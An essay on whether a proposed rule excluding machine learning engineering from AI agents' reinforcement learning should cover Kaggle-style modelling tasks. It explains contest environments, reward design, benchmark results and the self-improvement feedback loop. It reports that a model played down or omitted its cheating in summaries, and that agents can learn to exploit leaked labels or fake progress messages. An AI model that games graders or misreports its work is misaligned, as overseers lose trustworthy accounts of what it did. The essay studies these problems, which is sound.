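# Kaggle-style and tabular modelling tasks under a rule that excludes machine learning engineering from AI agent training

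## Kaggle-style modelling tasks and the proposed exclusion rule

Kaggle is a website that hosts predictive modelling contests. An organiser posts a dataset and chooses a metric, entrants build models to predict an outcome, and the site scores their predictions against hidden answers. Kaggle-style tasks are contests of this form, whether on Kaggle or copied from it. They are suitable for training AI agents (language models that act through tools, such as by writing and running code) because a program can grade every attempt.

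Kaggle-style modelling tasks also fall under one proposal for slowing the self-improvement of AI, which would exclude machine learning engineering from agents' training. Machine learning engineering means building, running and improving programs that train models on data. A bank analyst who predicts late payments with a few hundred small decision trees is doing this, but the work looks little like building a large language model, so it is an open question whether the rule should cover it.

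### The rule and the reason for it

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high scores. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 people in the industry, describes the set-up. The model gets a task and a workspace with tools, and an automatic grader scores its attempts. The training procedure then uses those scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The task, workspace and grader together are called an environment.

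The exclusion rule, then, is this: developers do not use machine learning engineering tasks as reinforcement learning environments for AI agents.

Researchers already train agents on machine learning engineering tasks, which the rule would forbid. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* treats these tasks as well suited to reinforcement learning because performance on held-out data can be used to grade the agent. It argues that updating an agent's weights on such tasks can use computing power better than prompting a stronger model that doesn't learn from them. Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments that include "nanoGPT speedrunning", a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

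The reason for the rule is a feedback loop that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems that get better at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. After full automation, the loop speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because research labour then grows fast enough to outrun diminishing returns, and progress fades if r is below 1. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI and call the uncertainty substantial. They also list shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow training runs as possible limits on the loop. The exclusion rule would act earlier, by delaying when agents can do most of the research.

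Some of the loop, in which AI speeds up AI development, is already visible. METR, a non-profit, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still ran the process. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative.

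The argument for the rule then has three steps. An agent that has never practised machine learning engineering should be worse at it, which should make the agent worse at AI research, and a laboratory that relies on worse agents should take longer to produce its next model. All three steps are conjectures, and agents may learn much of the missing skill from ordinary programming practice, which the rule does not exclude. For Kaggle-style tasks, the second step is the doubtful one, because someone can be very good at predicting late payments without knowing how to train a language model.

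The rule governs what developers train a model on and places no limit on what users may ask of the finished model. A lender could still ask an agent to model its loans, and the agent would try, using what it had learned from textbooks and code in pretraining (the initial training on large bodies of text), though it might do the job less well. The rule therefore differs from proposals about use, such as Manheim's in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, under which an AI system would refuse the work. Objections to limits on use don't automatically apply to the rule. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues against banning the use of AI to improve AI, on the grounds that technologies have always fed into their own improvement and that safety research also depends on the practice. A developer could accept both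 points and still leave certain tasks out of training.

### Four techniques and a table of loans

Classical predictive modelling uses established methods to predict an outcome from data. For example, a lender might have a table of past borrowers, with one row per person and one column per measured feature, and want to predict how many days late a new applicant's payments will be on average.

**Gradient boosting** builds a predictor from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. In symbols:

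F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + v·h_m(x)

Here x is one applicant's row, F_{m-1}(x) is the prediction so far, h_m is the new tree, and v is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each correction to limit the influence of any single tree. In this example, there are four borrowers and v = 0.5. Each tree can use only one yes-or-no question about one column.

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Days late | F_0 | F_1 | F_2 |
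|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24,000 | 18,000 | 37 | 20 | 25 | 28.5 |
| B | 30,000 | 6,000 | 23 | 20 | 25 | 21.5 |
| C | 60,000 | 21,000 | 17 | 20 | 15 | 18.5 |
| D | 75,000 | 9,000 | 3 | 20 | 15 | 11.5 |

The starting prediction F_0 is the average, 20 days, for everyone. The errors (actual minus predicted) are 17, 3, −3 and −17. In the first round the program tries every possible question and finds that "is income below 45,000?" reduces the squared error most. The average error is 10 for A and B, who answer yes, and −10 for C and D, who answer no. The tree h_1 outputs these averages, and the learning rate halves these outputs, so the predictions become 25, 25, 15 and 15.

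The errors are now 12, −2, 2 and −12, and the best question is now "is debt above 13,500?" The answer is yes for A and C, whose errors average 7, and no for B and D, whose errors average −7. Moving each prediction by half its group's average error, 3.5 up or down, gives the last column. The sum of squared errors has fallen from 596 to 296 to 149. A real program repeats this for hundreds of rounds on thousands of rows, usually with deeper trees.

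**Feature engineering** is making new input columns from raw data to improve a model's predictions. The lender might divide debt by income, which gives 0.75 for A and 0.12 for D. A tree that splits on one column at a time needs many splits to approximate that ratio, but the new column contains it directly. Tunguz, an investor who once worked with machine learning engineers at Google, compares this to adding, multiplying and dividing columns in a spreadsheet. He recalls that good features for predicting which advertisement to show could generate tens to hundreds of millions in extra revenue.

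**Hyperparameter search** means trying different settings of a training procedure and keeping those that score best on validation data, which are rows the model did not see while fitting. Here the settings include the number of rounds, the depth of each tree and v. Five round counts, five depths and four values of v make 100 combinations, so the program fits 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest validation error. If it tries enough combinations, one will score well by luck, which is why contests keep a further set of answers hidden.

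A **small neural network** can do the same prediction job. With ten input columns, 32 intermediate units and one output number, it has 385 adjustable weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many passes through the table, in whatever direction reduces the error. Large language models learn in a similar way, with vastly more weights and a different internal layout. Of the four techniques, this one is the closest to frontier work, so a rule that allows boosted trees might still exclude it.

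### What frontier training research involves

Frontier-scale training research is work on how to train the most capable general-purpose models, including their data, algorithms and distributed infrastructure (the systems that spread one training run over many thousands of chips). Chan and colleagues say its products include more efficient training, better synthetic data and training environments, and new paradigms.

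Much of this work happens after the initial training. The AI agents in *Athanor* (2026), a system for post-training research, start from a base model and must improve it across a range of abilities. Their starter code covers building datasets, fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning, distillation (training one model on the guidance of another) and merging saved versions of a model. The loan problem includes none of these steps, although both kinds of work involve repeatedly changing something, running it and reading the score.

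*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) offers another inventory. About 60 AI researchers wrote its 45 tasks, which cover ten areas, including choosing training data, designing architectures, making models cheaper to run and building better tests. Each task comes with a working baseline, and an agent's score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that it closes. In December 2026 the best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pre-training tasks. Agents that do well in a laboratory's daily work evidently still lack much of the skill that the exclusion rule would withhold, at least as this benchmark measures it.

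The two kinds of work differ most in scale. Suppose the lender has 100,000 past loans and 50 columns, and fits 500 trees, each six levels deep. At every level the program goes over each row and column about once, so the fit takes roughly 100,000 × 50 × 6 × 500, or 15 billion, elementary operations. A laptop can do that in seconds or minutes. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts a model as a frontier model when its training took more than 10^26 operations, around seven million billion times as many. The two kinds of operation differ, so the comparison is meaningful only to an order of magnitude. Trying a thousand settings for the loan model would take about a thousand times as many operations as a single fit, which is still almost thirteen powers of ten below the threshold. Chan and colleagues put the length of current frontier training runs at up to three months or more.

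The compute gap shows that fitting boosted trees does not amount to frontier training, but not whether practice at one helps with the other. Researchers do not test every idea at full size. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small experiments already works, though they add that low-compute experiments may reveal little about what happens at the frontier. An agent could pick up a useful research habit on a problem that needs little compute.

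### Tabular, Kaggle-style and machine learning engineering

People often use these three labels as though they were interchangeable, and the scope of the rule depends on keeping them apart.

Tabular tasks use data arranged in rows and columns. The loan problem is one example. Adding up last quarter's sales by region is another, but it doesn't involve training a model, so the exclusion rule would not apply to it.

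Kaggle-style tasks are named for their format, which consists of data, a fixed metric and hidden test labels. The data may be tables, images, text or audio. In a Stanford course project, Sachdeva used reinforcement learning to train an agent on "random acts of pizza", a Kaggle contest about classifying text. An image contest can easily require adapting a large pretrained neural network on specialised chips, which is much closer to a frontier laboratory's work than anything the lender does.

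Of the three, machine learning engineering covers the widest range of model training, including the lender's boosted trees, the image contest and the frontier run. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents 75 Kaggle contests as a test of machine learning engineering. That is a fair description of the contests, but the field includes much other work. Wijk, Lin and colleagues built RE-Bench from seven open-ended problems in machine learning research engineering and had 61 human experts attempt them in eight-hour sittings.

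The wording of an exemption therefore matters. An exemption for "Kaggle-style tasks" would allow image contests that involve training large neural networks. An exemption for "tabular tasks" would exclude those contests but allow the lender's problem, even if no contest had ever used it.

### Where the positions come from

A limited search found no published rule that excludes machine learning engineering tasks, Kaggle-style tasks included, from agents' reinforcement learning, though a more thorough one might. It did find related ideas. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an international regime that prohibits training runs above a compute threshold and restricts research that would undermine it. Chan, Winter and colleagues want reporting requirements, possible limits on how fast capabilities may rise and ways to pause automated research, but they don't address which tasks may be used in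 training. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a 2023 proposal, concerns the documents used to train a model.

Filtering documents also comes closest to being a tested method. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second update, describes early evidence that removing harmful material from pretraining data may prevent complex abilities, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as producing offensive text. It warns that filtering can make models less useful. The pattern may not hold for reinforcement learning tasks, because withholding practice is a different intervention from filtering text. If it did hold, it would mildly support the exclusion rule, since AI research is among the most complex abilities.

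The three positions on Kaggle-style tasks are therefore reconstructed from arguments about related questions, and as far as is known, none of the people or organisations named above has endorsed any of them. The first would exclude all of these tasks, because they exercise the same cycle of writing training code, running it and improving the score that AI research relies on. The second would permit all of them, because the methods are old, need little compute, differ greatly from frontier training, and are useful to many people who will never build a language model. The third would permit some, most plausibly boosted trees and regression on tables, and exclude those closer to training large neural networks.

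## How a modelling contest becomes a training environment

A finished Kaggle contest is nearly a training environment already, and its leaderboard records how well people did. It usually lacks the test labels, because Kaggle often keeps them private even after a contest ends. Anyone who wants to train or test an agent on the contest has to create a replacement test set with known labels, write a grader and make everything run without Kaggle.

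Chan and colleagues at OpenAI converted contests into tasks by hand to build MLE-bench, which they meant as a test, not as training material. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave most of the work to a group of AI agents and used the resulting tasks to train another agent. The steps are much the same in both.

### From an old contest to a working task

The first step is to pick contests and collect their data, descriptions and leaderboards. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed contests and dropped the less carefully vetted "community" ones, which left 586. From these they kept contests that require current methods, have a metric that a program can compute locally, and take answers as a CSV file (a plain-text table). Seventy-five passed, and seven more went into a set for developing agents. Du and colleagues began with 11,649 listings and used software for the first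 round of filtering. By default, a contest had to be over, with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 GB of data. Their pipeline produced 160 tasks, and human reviewers removed six with faults in the labels or the scoring.

The next step is to create a hidden test set. Suppose the lender from the earlier example had run a contest with 100,000 past loans. MLE-bench usually holds back 10% of the labelled rows, so the agent would get 90,000 complete rows and 10,000 rows without the "days late" column. The missing values would be in a file the agent cannot open.

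A purely random split can spoil the task. Chan and colleagues held back all the records of some patients in a contest about the progress of a lung disease, because an agent that has seen some of a patient's records can predict the others without learning much about the disease. They held back the last seven days of data in a contest about clothing purchases, since the point was to predict what customers would buy next.

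The grader is a short program. It matches the agent's predictions to the hidden answers, computes the contest's metric and looks up where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard. MLE-bench then applies Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | top 24 (40%) | top 12 (20%) | top 6 (10%) |
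| 150 | top 60 (40%) | top 30 (20%) | top 10 |
| 500 | top 100 | top 50 | top 11 |
| 2,000 | top 200 (10%) | top 100 (5%) | top 14 |

A bronze medal means beating 60% of the entrants in a small contest or 90% in a large one. The comparison with people is approximate, because the test rows are often new and an agent can use methods invented after the contest closed.

The next step is to check that the task works. In Du and colleagues' pipeline, one agent runs each task on the real data, and another looks for missing files, wrong formats, labels that are all the same, and rows that appear in both the training and the test set. Errors go back to the agents that wrote the code.

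Some contests leak their answers despite careful checking. In "Random acts of pizza", the text contest on which Sachdeva trained an agent, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded. The data include the giver's username, where known, which reveals the answer. At least three other MLE-bench contests leak their test labels in some way. Leaks inflate scores in a test, but they do more harm in training because the agent would learn to look for them.

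### Letting the agent experiment

MLE-bench gives an agent up to 24 hours per contest on a machine with one graphics chip. The agent has to write a program that trains a predictive model, and the predictions must come from that model rather than from the agent's own knowledge. It may not look up other people's solutions. A tool checks whether the file of predictions has the right format but doesn't reveal the score, so the agent must set aside some of its labelled rows as validation data to judge its progress.

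The workspace that Du and colleagues designed saves every version of the agent's code and its results in a branching tree. The agent can return to an older version, try a different direction, mark a result as untrustworthy, or replace the entry it plans to submit. It can take up to 3,000 steps over 12 hours in each contest.

Training an agent on modelling contests is slow. A test in ordinary software engineering takes seconds, but in a contest the agent has to train a predictive model before it gets any feedback on its idea. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of the code took an average of 196 seconds across 60 MLE-bench contests, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of runs.

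Their solution was to make up new contests with very little data. One AI agent strips a real contest down to its structure, moves it to a different subject and invents a hidden rule that links the inputs to the labels:

label = f(z) + ε

Here z is the measured features and ε is noise. In one example, a contest to classify animal photographs becomes one to rate road damage, where the share of edge pixels in a picture determines the severity and blurring supplies the noise. A second agent writes code to generate the pictures and labels, then runs several simple methods on them to set the score thresholds. If the thresholds are in the wrong order, so that a supposedly weak method beats a strong one, the pipeline discards the contest. The 60 real contests yielded 848 synthetic ones for training. Each has between 50 and 200 examples, and the average run takes 14 seconds.

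The supply of Kaggle-style tasks therefore doesn't depend on Kaggle, and an exclusion rule that named particular contests or datasets would miss all 848.

### From score to reward

The last step converts the score into a form the training procedure can use. Raw scores are awkward to use because some metrics rise as predictions improve, others fall, and their scales differ.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained a separate copy of a model for each contest, so they could use the raw score as the reward and flip its sign where lower was better. To distinguish a program that crashed on its last line from one that couldn't load the data, they gave −10 for complete failure and added 0.1 for each stage the program got through, such as loading the data or building the model. Printed messages showed how far it got. A separate copy of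 the model, which was not being trained, inserted these messages, because otherwise the agent could have learned to print them without doing the work.

They also found that training favoured quick programs over slower, better ones. In training time T, a program that takes Δt to run and is chosen with probability π will finish about π·T/Δt times. If the agent is equally likely to choose a one-minute program and a ten-minute program, in an hour the first finishes about 30 times and the second about 3 times, so the quick one has ten times the influence on the weights. In the pizza contest, the agent settled on a simple regression that ran in under a second, although slower methods did better. Multiplying each update by the program's running time cancels Δt, since 30 × 1 equals 3 × 10.

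Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, use ranks, which mean the same thing in every contest. An entry that would have come p-th among N people has a score s of 1 − p/N, so 300th place out of 1,000 gives 0.7. The reward combines s with the progress since the agent's previous valid score, s_p:

R = (1 − α)·s + α·max(0, (s − s_p)/(1 − s_p))

If α is 0.5 and the previous entry scored 0.4, the agent has closed half the gap to a perfect rank, and R is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6.

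Cai and colleagues have the agent make eight attempts from the same starting point, then adjust each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If four attempts earned 0.2 and four earned 0.6, the adjusted rewards would be −1 and +1. When all eight earn the same reward, the differences from the mean are zero and the agent learns nothing. To avoid wasting computing power, they favour starting points where rewards vary and there is still room to improve. They also turn every attempt into a new starting point, with crashes becoming debugging tasks and valid entries becoming improvement tasks, so a single contest can supply many exercises.

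Zhou and colleagues give 0.1 points for following the required format, 0.3 for a valid entry, 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 for bronze, another 0.2 for silver and another 0.1 for gold. These points are cumulative, so an entry that wins silver can score up to 0.9.

Du and colleagues also base their reward on medals, but the agent receives it after every experiment rather than at the end of the run. A crash caused by the agent earns −1.0, and an experiment that produces nothing to score earns −0.6. A valid entry earns −0.4 if it wins no medal, 1.0 if it wins bronze or silver, and 2.0 if it wins gold. A trend term adds 0.2 if a valid entry beats the previous valid one, or subtracts 0.2 if it does worse. The term is zero for a tie or a first valid entry.

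Here is a run of three entries in the lender's contest, which is scored by average error in days. Bronze requires 5.0 or less, and gold requires 4.2 or less.

| Entry | What the agent tried | Error | Medal | Base reward | Trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear regression on the raw columns | 6.1 | none | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Boosted trees with a debt-to-income column | 4.1 | gold | 2.0 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
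| 3 | Small neural network | 4.8 | bronze | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Each total applies to everything the agent wrote between one result and the next, useful or not. Training makes the steps that led to the boosted trees much more likely, and the steps before the first entry somewhat less likely. The neural network did worse than the previous entry, but its reward of 0.8 is still positive, so training also makes the steps that led to it more likely, though by less. An entry that improves but still misses bronze earns −0.2, so training makes the steps that led to it less likely. The scheme mostly rewards winning medals and adjusts only slightly for progress.

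### MLE-bench scores since 2024

MLE-bench has 75 contests, of which 22 are low complexity, 38 medium and 15 high. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to a low-complexity contest in under two hours, excluding model training time, while a high-complexity contest would take more than ten. When Chan and colleagues published the benchmark in October 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of contests. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its solutions to Kaggle contests. With eight attempts per contest, the agent won at least one medal in 34.1% of them.

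Those figures are now out of date. In February 2026, Disarray, a system that combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reached 77.8% on the full set, though its makers acknowledged that it had used leaked test labels. The best systems without such a disclosure, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, scored 61.3%.

Language models may also remember old contests, since winners often publish their solutions. Chan and colleagues found no sign that this raised GPT-4o's scores. The model did no better on contests it seemed to know well, and its medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, when they rewrote the descriptions to disguise the contests' origins. They did not claim the same for later models, which may have seen far more of the material.

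Running the full benchmark once takes 1,800 GPU hours, so most studies that train agents use MLE-bench Lite, the 22 low-complexity contests. These contests are also easier, and the agent that won medals in about 17% of the full set won them in 36% of these.

Only four of the 22 Lite contests are tabular. One is about taxi fares in New York, one is about the properties of transparent conductors, and two are practice problems from Kaggle's "Tabular Playground" series. Ten involve images, six text and two audio. The categories are slightly loose, since the pizza contest counts as text but also has ordinary columns. The harder contests also lean towards images and text, with several on pressed plants and others on wildlife photographs and student essays. In a talk about the benchmark, Chan and colleagues advertised it as "not all XGBoost", referring to a popular program for gradient boosting.

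A medal rate on MLE-bench therefore gives little information about how well agents model tabular data. The top score in both playground contests also barely differs from the median, so a medal depends on a tiny difference in accuracy.

### Gains on contests of the same kind

Four studies found that training on these environments makes agents better at Kaggle-style tasks, though the studies differ in how closely their test contests resembled the training ones.

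In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained and tested a model on the same contests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion weights, on one contest at a time for one to three days each, and compared it with much larger models from 2024 that worked on the same contests without further training. They counted the small model as having the best final score on 8 of 12 contests, although their published averages put it first on only 7. They had picked contests where the small model could already produce a valid entry, and they took its best score from 128 attempts. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn a particular contest by practising it, but little evidence about how it would do on new ones. Training improved the small model's scores on all three tabular contests, but the model came first only on the one about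 conductors.

The other studies tested on contests that the agent had not trained on. Cai and colleagues took their training tasks from MLE-Dojo, a collection of Kaggle contests packaged as interactive environments, and removed 68 that overlapped with MLE-bench, leaving 134. Reinforcement learning on these raised the Lite medal rate of a 30-billion-weight model from 27.3% to 51.5%, or about five more contests out of 22. A plain version of the same algorithm reached only 34.9%, slightly less than the 36.4% that the model reached by imitating successful attempts.

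The synthetic contests also helped, but less. Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of model on them, and the Lite medal rate rose from 13.6% to 22.7% for the smallest, from 18.2% to 22.7% for the middle one and from 13.6% to 27.3% for the largest. One contest is worth 4.5 points, so these gains amount to two, one and three contests. Zhou and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs, and a difference of one contest could easily be luck. Training did not improve the largest model's medal rate when it ran in AIDE instead of the set-up it had trained in, but in another set-up, AIRA, the rate rose from 18.2% to 27.3%. On 62 contests from MLE-Dojo, its average rank against people improved in both of the set-ups they tried, though only slightly in one.

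Results can be safely compared only within a study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won medals in 31.8% of the Lite contests in Zhou and colleagues' set-up and in 60.6% in Cai and colleagues' set-up.

Du and colleagues report the highest figures. The Lite medal rate of their 35-billion-parameter agent, MLExpert, rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, matching much larger models. They also report gains on other kinds of task, including algorithm design. The table gives medal rates in their own workspace and, where they had a result, in a general-purpose coding tool, either Claude Code or Codex.

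| Model | Medal rate, MLExpert's workspace | Medal rate, general coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (before training) | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| MLExpert (after training) | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview | 63.6% | no result |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |

Each figure for the larger models comes from one evaluation, while those for the 35-billion-parameter models are averages of three. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the middle column by one contest.

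Reinforcement learning accounts for less than a third of MLExpert's improvement. Du and colleagues first trained the model to imitate recorded sessions in two stages. The first stage covered general coding and tool use, and raised the model's score from 37.9% to 47.0%. The second used sessions on scientific problems and sessions in which a stronger model, GLM-5.2, worked on Kaggle contests, and raised the score to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning then added 10.6 points, or a little over two contests. Starting from the same point, two reinforcement learning methods that are more conventional slightly lowered the score, to 56.1% and 60.6%.

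This matters for the exclusion rule, which covers only reinforcement learning. A developer could obey the rule, train a model to imitate recorded sessions on Kaggle contests, and still get most of the gain that Du and colleagues report. Imitation isn't always so effective. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on 60 recorded sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the more than 600 sessions that Du and colleagues used, the medal rates of the two smaller models did not change.

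### Methods for tables and a routine for experiments

Some of what an agent can learn from these contests is useful mainly on tables, such as when boosted trees are likely to beat a neural network, how to turn a column of postcodes into numbers, which ratios and group averages tend to help, and how deep to make the trees. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang observed that their agents first stopped making trivial mistakes, such as failing to load the data, and then began to improve their feature engineering and hyperparameters. Knowledge like this is of limited use to someone training a large language model, because text has no columns to combine.

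The rest is a routine for running experiments that would apply to almost any task with a score. The agent sets aside validation data, gets a crude version working, reads the error message when something breaks, and decides whether to refine the current idea or drop it. It also has to notice when a score is too good to be true. Agents in 2024 were bad at much of this. Chan and colleagues saw them overload the machine's memory, ignore how long their code would take to run, and stop within minutes when they had a whole day.

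Several of the measured gains look like improvements in the routine. The agent trained by Cai and colleagues needed an average of 3.7 steps to reach its first valid entry, down from 18.5 before training, and it produced a valid entry every time. The largest model in the study by Zhou and colleagues produced valid entries in all of the Lite contests after training, up from 68.2%. It was trained on invented data with hidden rules that no real contest shares, so facts about particular datasets can't explain its improvement.

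Contests teach only part of the routine, however. Chan and colleagues regard preparing datasets, managing long training runs and debugging weak models as core skills in AI research, and MLE-bench exercises all three. But a contest comes with clean data, a clear question and a fixed metric, so an agent trained only on contests gets no practice at finding the question and the metric, which is often part of real research.

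We don't know how much of the gains came from table methods and how much from the routine. All three studies that tested on new contests trained on a mixture of data types. About a quarter of the synthetic tasks, for example, were tabular, and nearly half involved images. None trained an agent on tables alone and then tested it on something else, the experiment that would best separate the two.

A single contest can also involve both classical methods and large neural networks. Du and colleagues describe a run in which MLExpert had to identify birds from sound recordings. MLExpert began with gradient boosting on measurements of the audio, then used features from a pretrained neural network, and finally fine-tuned a second pretrained network, adjusting its training schedule and averaging several saved versions of it. The score on the contest's metric, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 to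 0.964. The first third of the run was classical predictive modelling, and most of the rest was practice in training neural networks.

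## The case for excluding all of these tasks

The run on bird recordings that Du and colleagues describe began with boosted trees and ended with a fine-tuned neural network. A rule that permitted the trees and forbade the network would have had to stop the agent partway through. A rule with no exemption avoids this problem, and the argument for one has four premises:

1. An agent in a modelling contest practises the same cycle of proposing, training, measuring and revising that AI researchers use.
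2. Contests are a cheap and plentiful source of automatically graded practice, so exempting them may exempt much of the supply.
3. A broad rule leaves developers less room to relabel a forbidden task as a permitted one.
4. A mistaken exemption may be harder to reverse than a mistaken exclusion.

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Several developers and writers have published parts of it, without proposing the rule.

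### The same cycle of work

Du and colleagues define a modelling task as a description, some data and a metric. The agent looks for the solution y* that has the highest score of all possible solutions:

y* = argmax S(y)

Here y is a complete program and S(y) is its score, where higher is better. In the lender's contest, y would clean the loan table, add the debt-to-income column, fit the trees and write out the predictions. If we replace the loan table with a body of text and the trees with a small language model, the formula still applies.

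OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a task of exactly that kind, the NanoGPT test. The agent gets one graphics chip and the code for training a small language model, and it has to get the small model to a target accuracy as quickly as possible. The score is the fraction of the baseline's training time that the agent saves, so cutting a 40-minute run to 10 minutes would earn 0.75. The best human solution scores about 0.72. The agent works through the same cycle as in the lender's contest.

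Du and colleagues describe AI that develops AI as "a pathway toward recursive self-improvement", the feedback loop that the exclusion rule is meant to slow, and they treat machine learning engineering as a practical way to pursue it. They offer this as a reason to train agents on contests, but a supporter of exclusion could accept their description and conclude that agents should not be trained on them. The paper states this aim in its introduction, which is weak evidence that the training achieves it.

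This premise is too broad, because its formula fits almost any task with a score. An agent that speeds up a sorting program also proposes changes, runs them, measures the results and revises, and the exclusion rule permits that kind of practice. Contests add doubt about whether a measured improvement is real. A sorting program that takes half as long is plainly better, while a loan model whose validation error falls from 4.15 days to 4.10 may have improved only by chance. AI researchers face that doubt constantly, so the premise is more plausible for the narrower skill of judging whether an improvement is real than for the cycle as a whole.

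A contest also has a fixed metric, so the agent does not have to choose its own measure of success, which current models do badly. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) quotes METR's finding that Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Anthropic adds that AI speeds up its own work mainly in engineering execution rather than research judgement. This helps the case for exclusion a little, because agents practise execution in contests, but it also means that an agent could keep getting better at contests without improving at much of what still holds AI research back.

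### Modelling tasks as tests of AI research ability

Two leading developers have used predictive modelling to judge how close their models are to doing AI research.

In April 2026, OpenAI listed MLE-bench under "AI Self-Improvement" in its system card for GPT-5.5. The test used 30 of the benchmark's contests and counted a bronze medal as success. It was one of four tests OpenAI used to check whether the model had reached the threshold it calls High, which it equates with a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI concluded from the results that it could rule out High capability, although its statement of this conclusion refers to an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

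OpenAI replaced much of this set in July, when it released GPT-5.6. It dropped one test because models were nearing the maximum score and another because some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions. It kept the Kaggle contests in a new version, MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. Some come from the original benchmark, and others date from 2025 and 2026, such as the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge. Agents may submit up to three entries and see how each one scores on the test data. OpenAI now generates a pool of strong solutions with extra computing power and reports the percentage that the agent's solution beats, instead of using medals. A solution that beat 150 out of 200 would score 75. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-6 Astra in September.

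Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both include a time-series forecasting task in the "Internal AI research evaluation suite". Time-series forecasting means predicting later values in a sequence, such as next month's sales, from earlier ones. The suite also includes speeding up the training of a language model.

In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic calls these "rule-out" tests, meaning that a model that failed them probably lacked the abilities to speed up AI research much. On the hard version of the forecasting task, Anthropic treats a mean squared error below 5.3 as equivalent to 40 hours of human effort. Mythos 5 reached 4.51, and recent models pass every test in the suite except one, so Anthropic no longer relies on the forecasting result, though it still reports it. It now judges the model mostly by how it performs in the company's daily work and by whether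 overall capabilities are rising faster than the earlier trend. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the same approach to a later model, saying the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that he saw no sign of a fix.

OpenAI still counts Kaggle-style tasks as evidence about self-improvement, and Anthropic has stopped giving its forecasting task any weight in the decision. We can't infer much about training from either practice. A model that fails a rule-out test like sales forecasting probably can't do AI research, but passing doesn't show that it can. Mythos 5 passes the forecasting task easily, yet Anthropic says it "does not seem close" to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

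A task can also measure an ability without teaching it. An optician's chart measures eyesight, but someone who memorises the letters sees no better. An agent could similarly raise its medal rate by learning which tree depths tend to win. In OpenAI's April results, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 Thinking on the Kaggle contests but was not significantly better at finding 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments. This hints that a model can improve at the contests without improving at other research work, but it is only one pair of models, and the results don't show what either had practised. Settling the matter would take transfer experiments.

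Supporters of exclusion can argue that training an agent on contests makes its contest scores a poorer measure of its general ability. The rule does not restrict testing, so a developer that followed it could still use Kaggle-style tasks as a warning sign. The tasks can also test honesty. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol modelling tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI, the model often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its work for the user.

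### A cheap supply of practice

If an agent learns a little from each contest, the number of contests matters. Du and colleagues had 288 for training. One attempt at each, at up to 12 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, would take at most 3,456 chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $3, that is about $10,000. A hundred attempts at each would cost about $1 million, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

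Problems from real AI research are much scarcer than contest problems. OpenAI's debugging test has 41 bugs, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Its former test on research bottlenecks had only 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. A laboratory can't easily produce thousands more, because its researchers have to run into them first. Contests don't depend on this, so exempting them would allow the kind of practice that is easiest to scale up.

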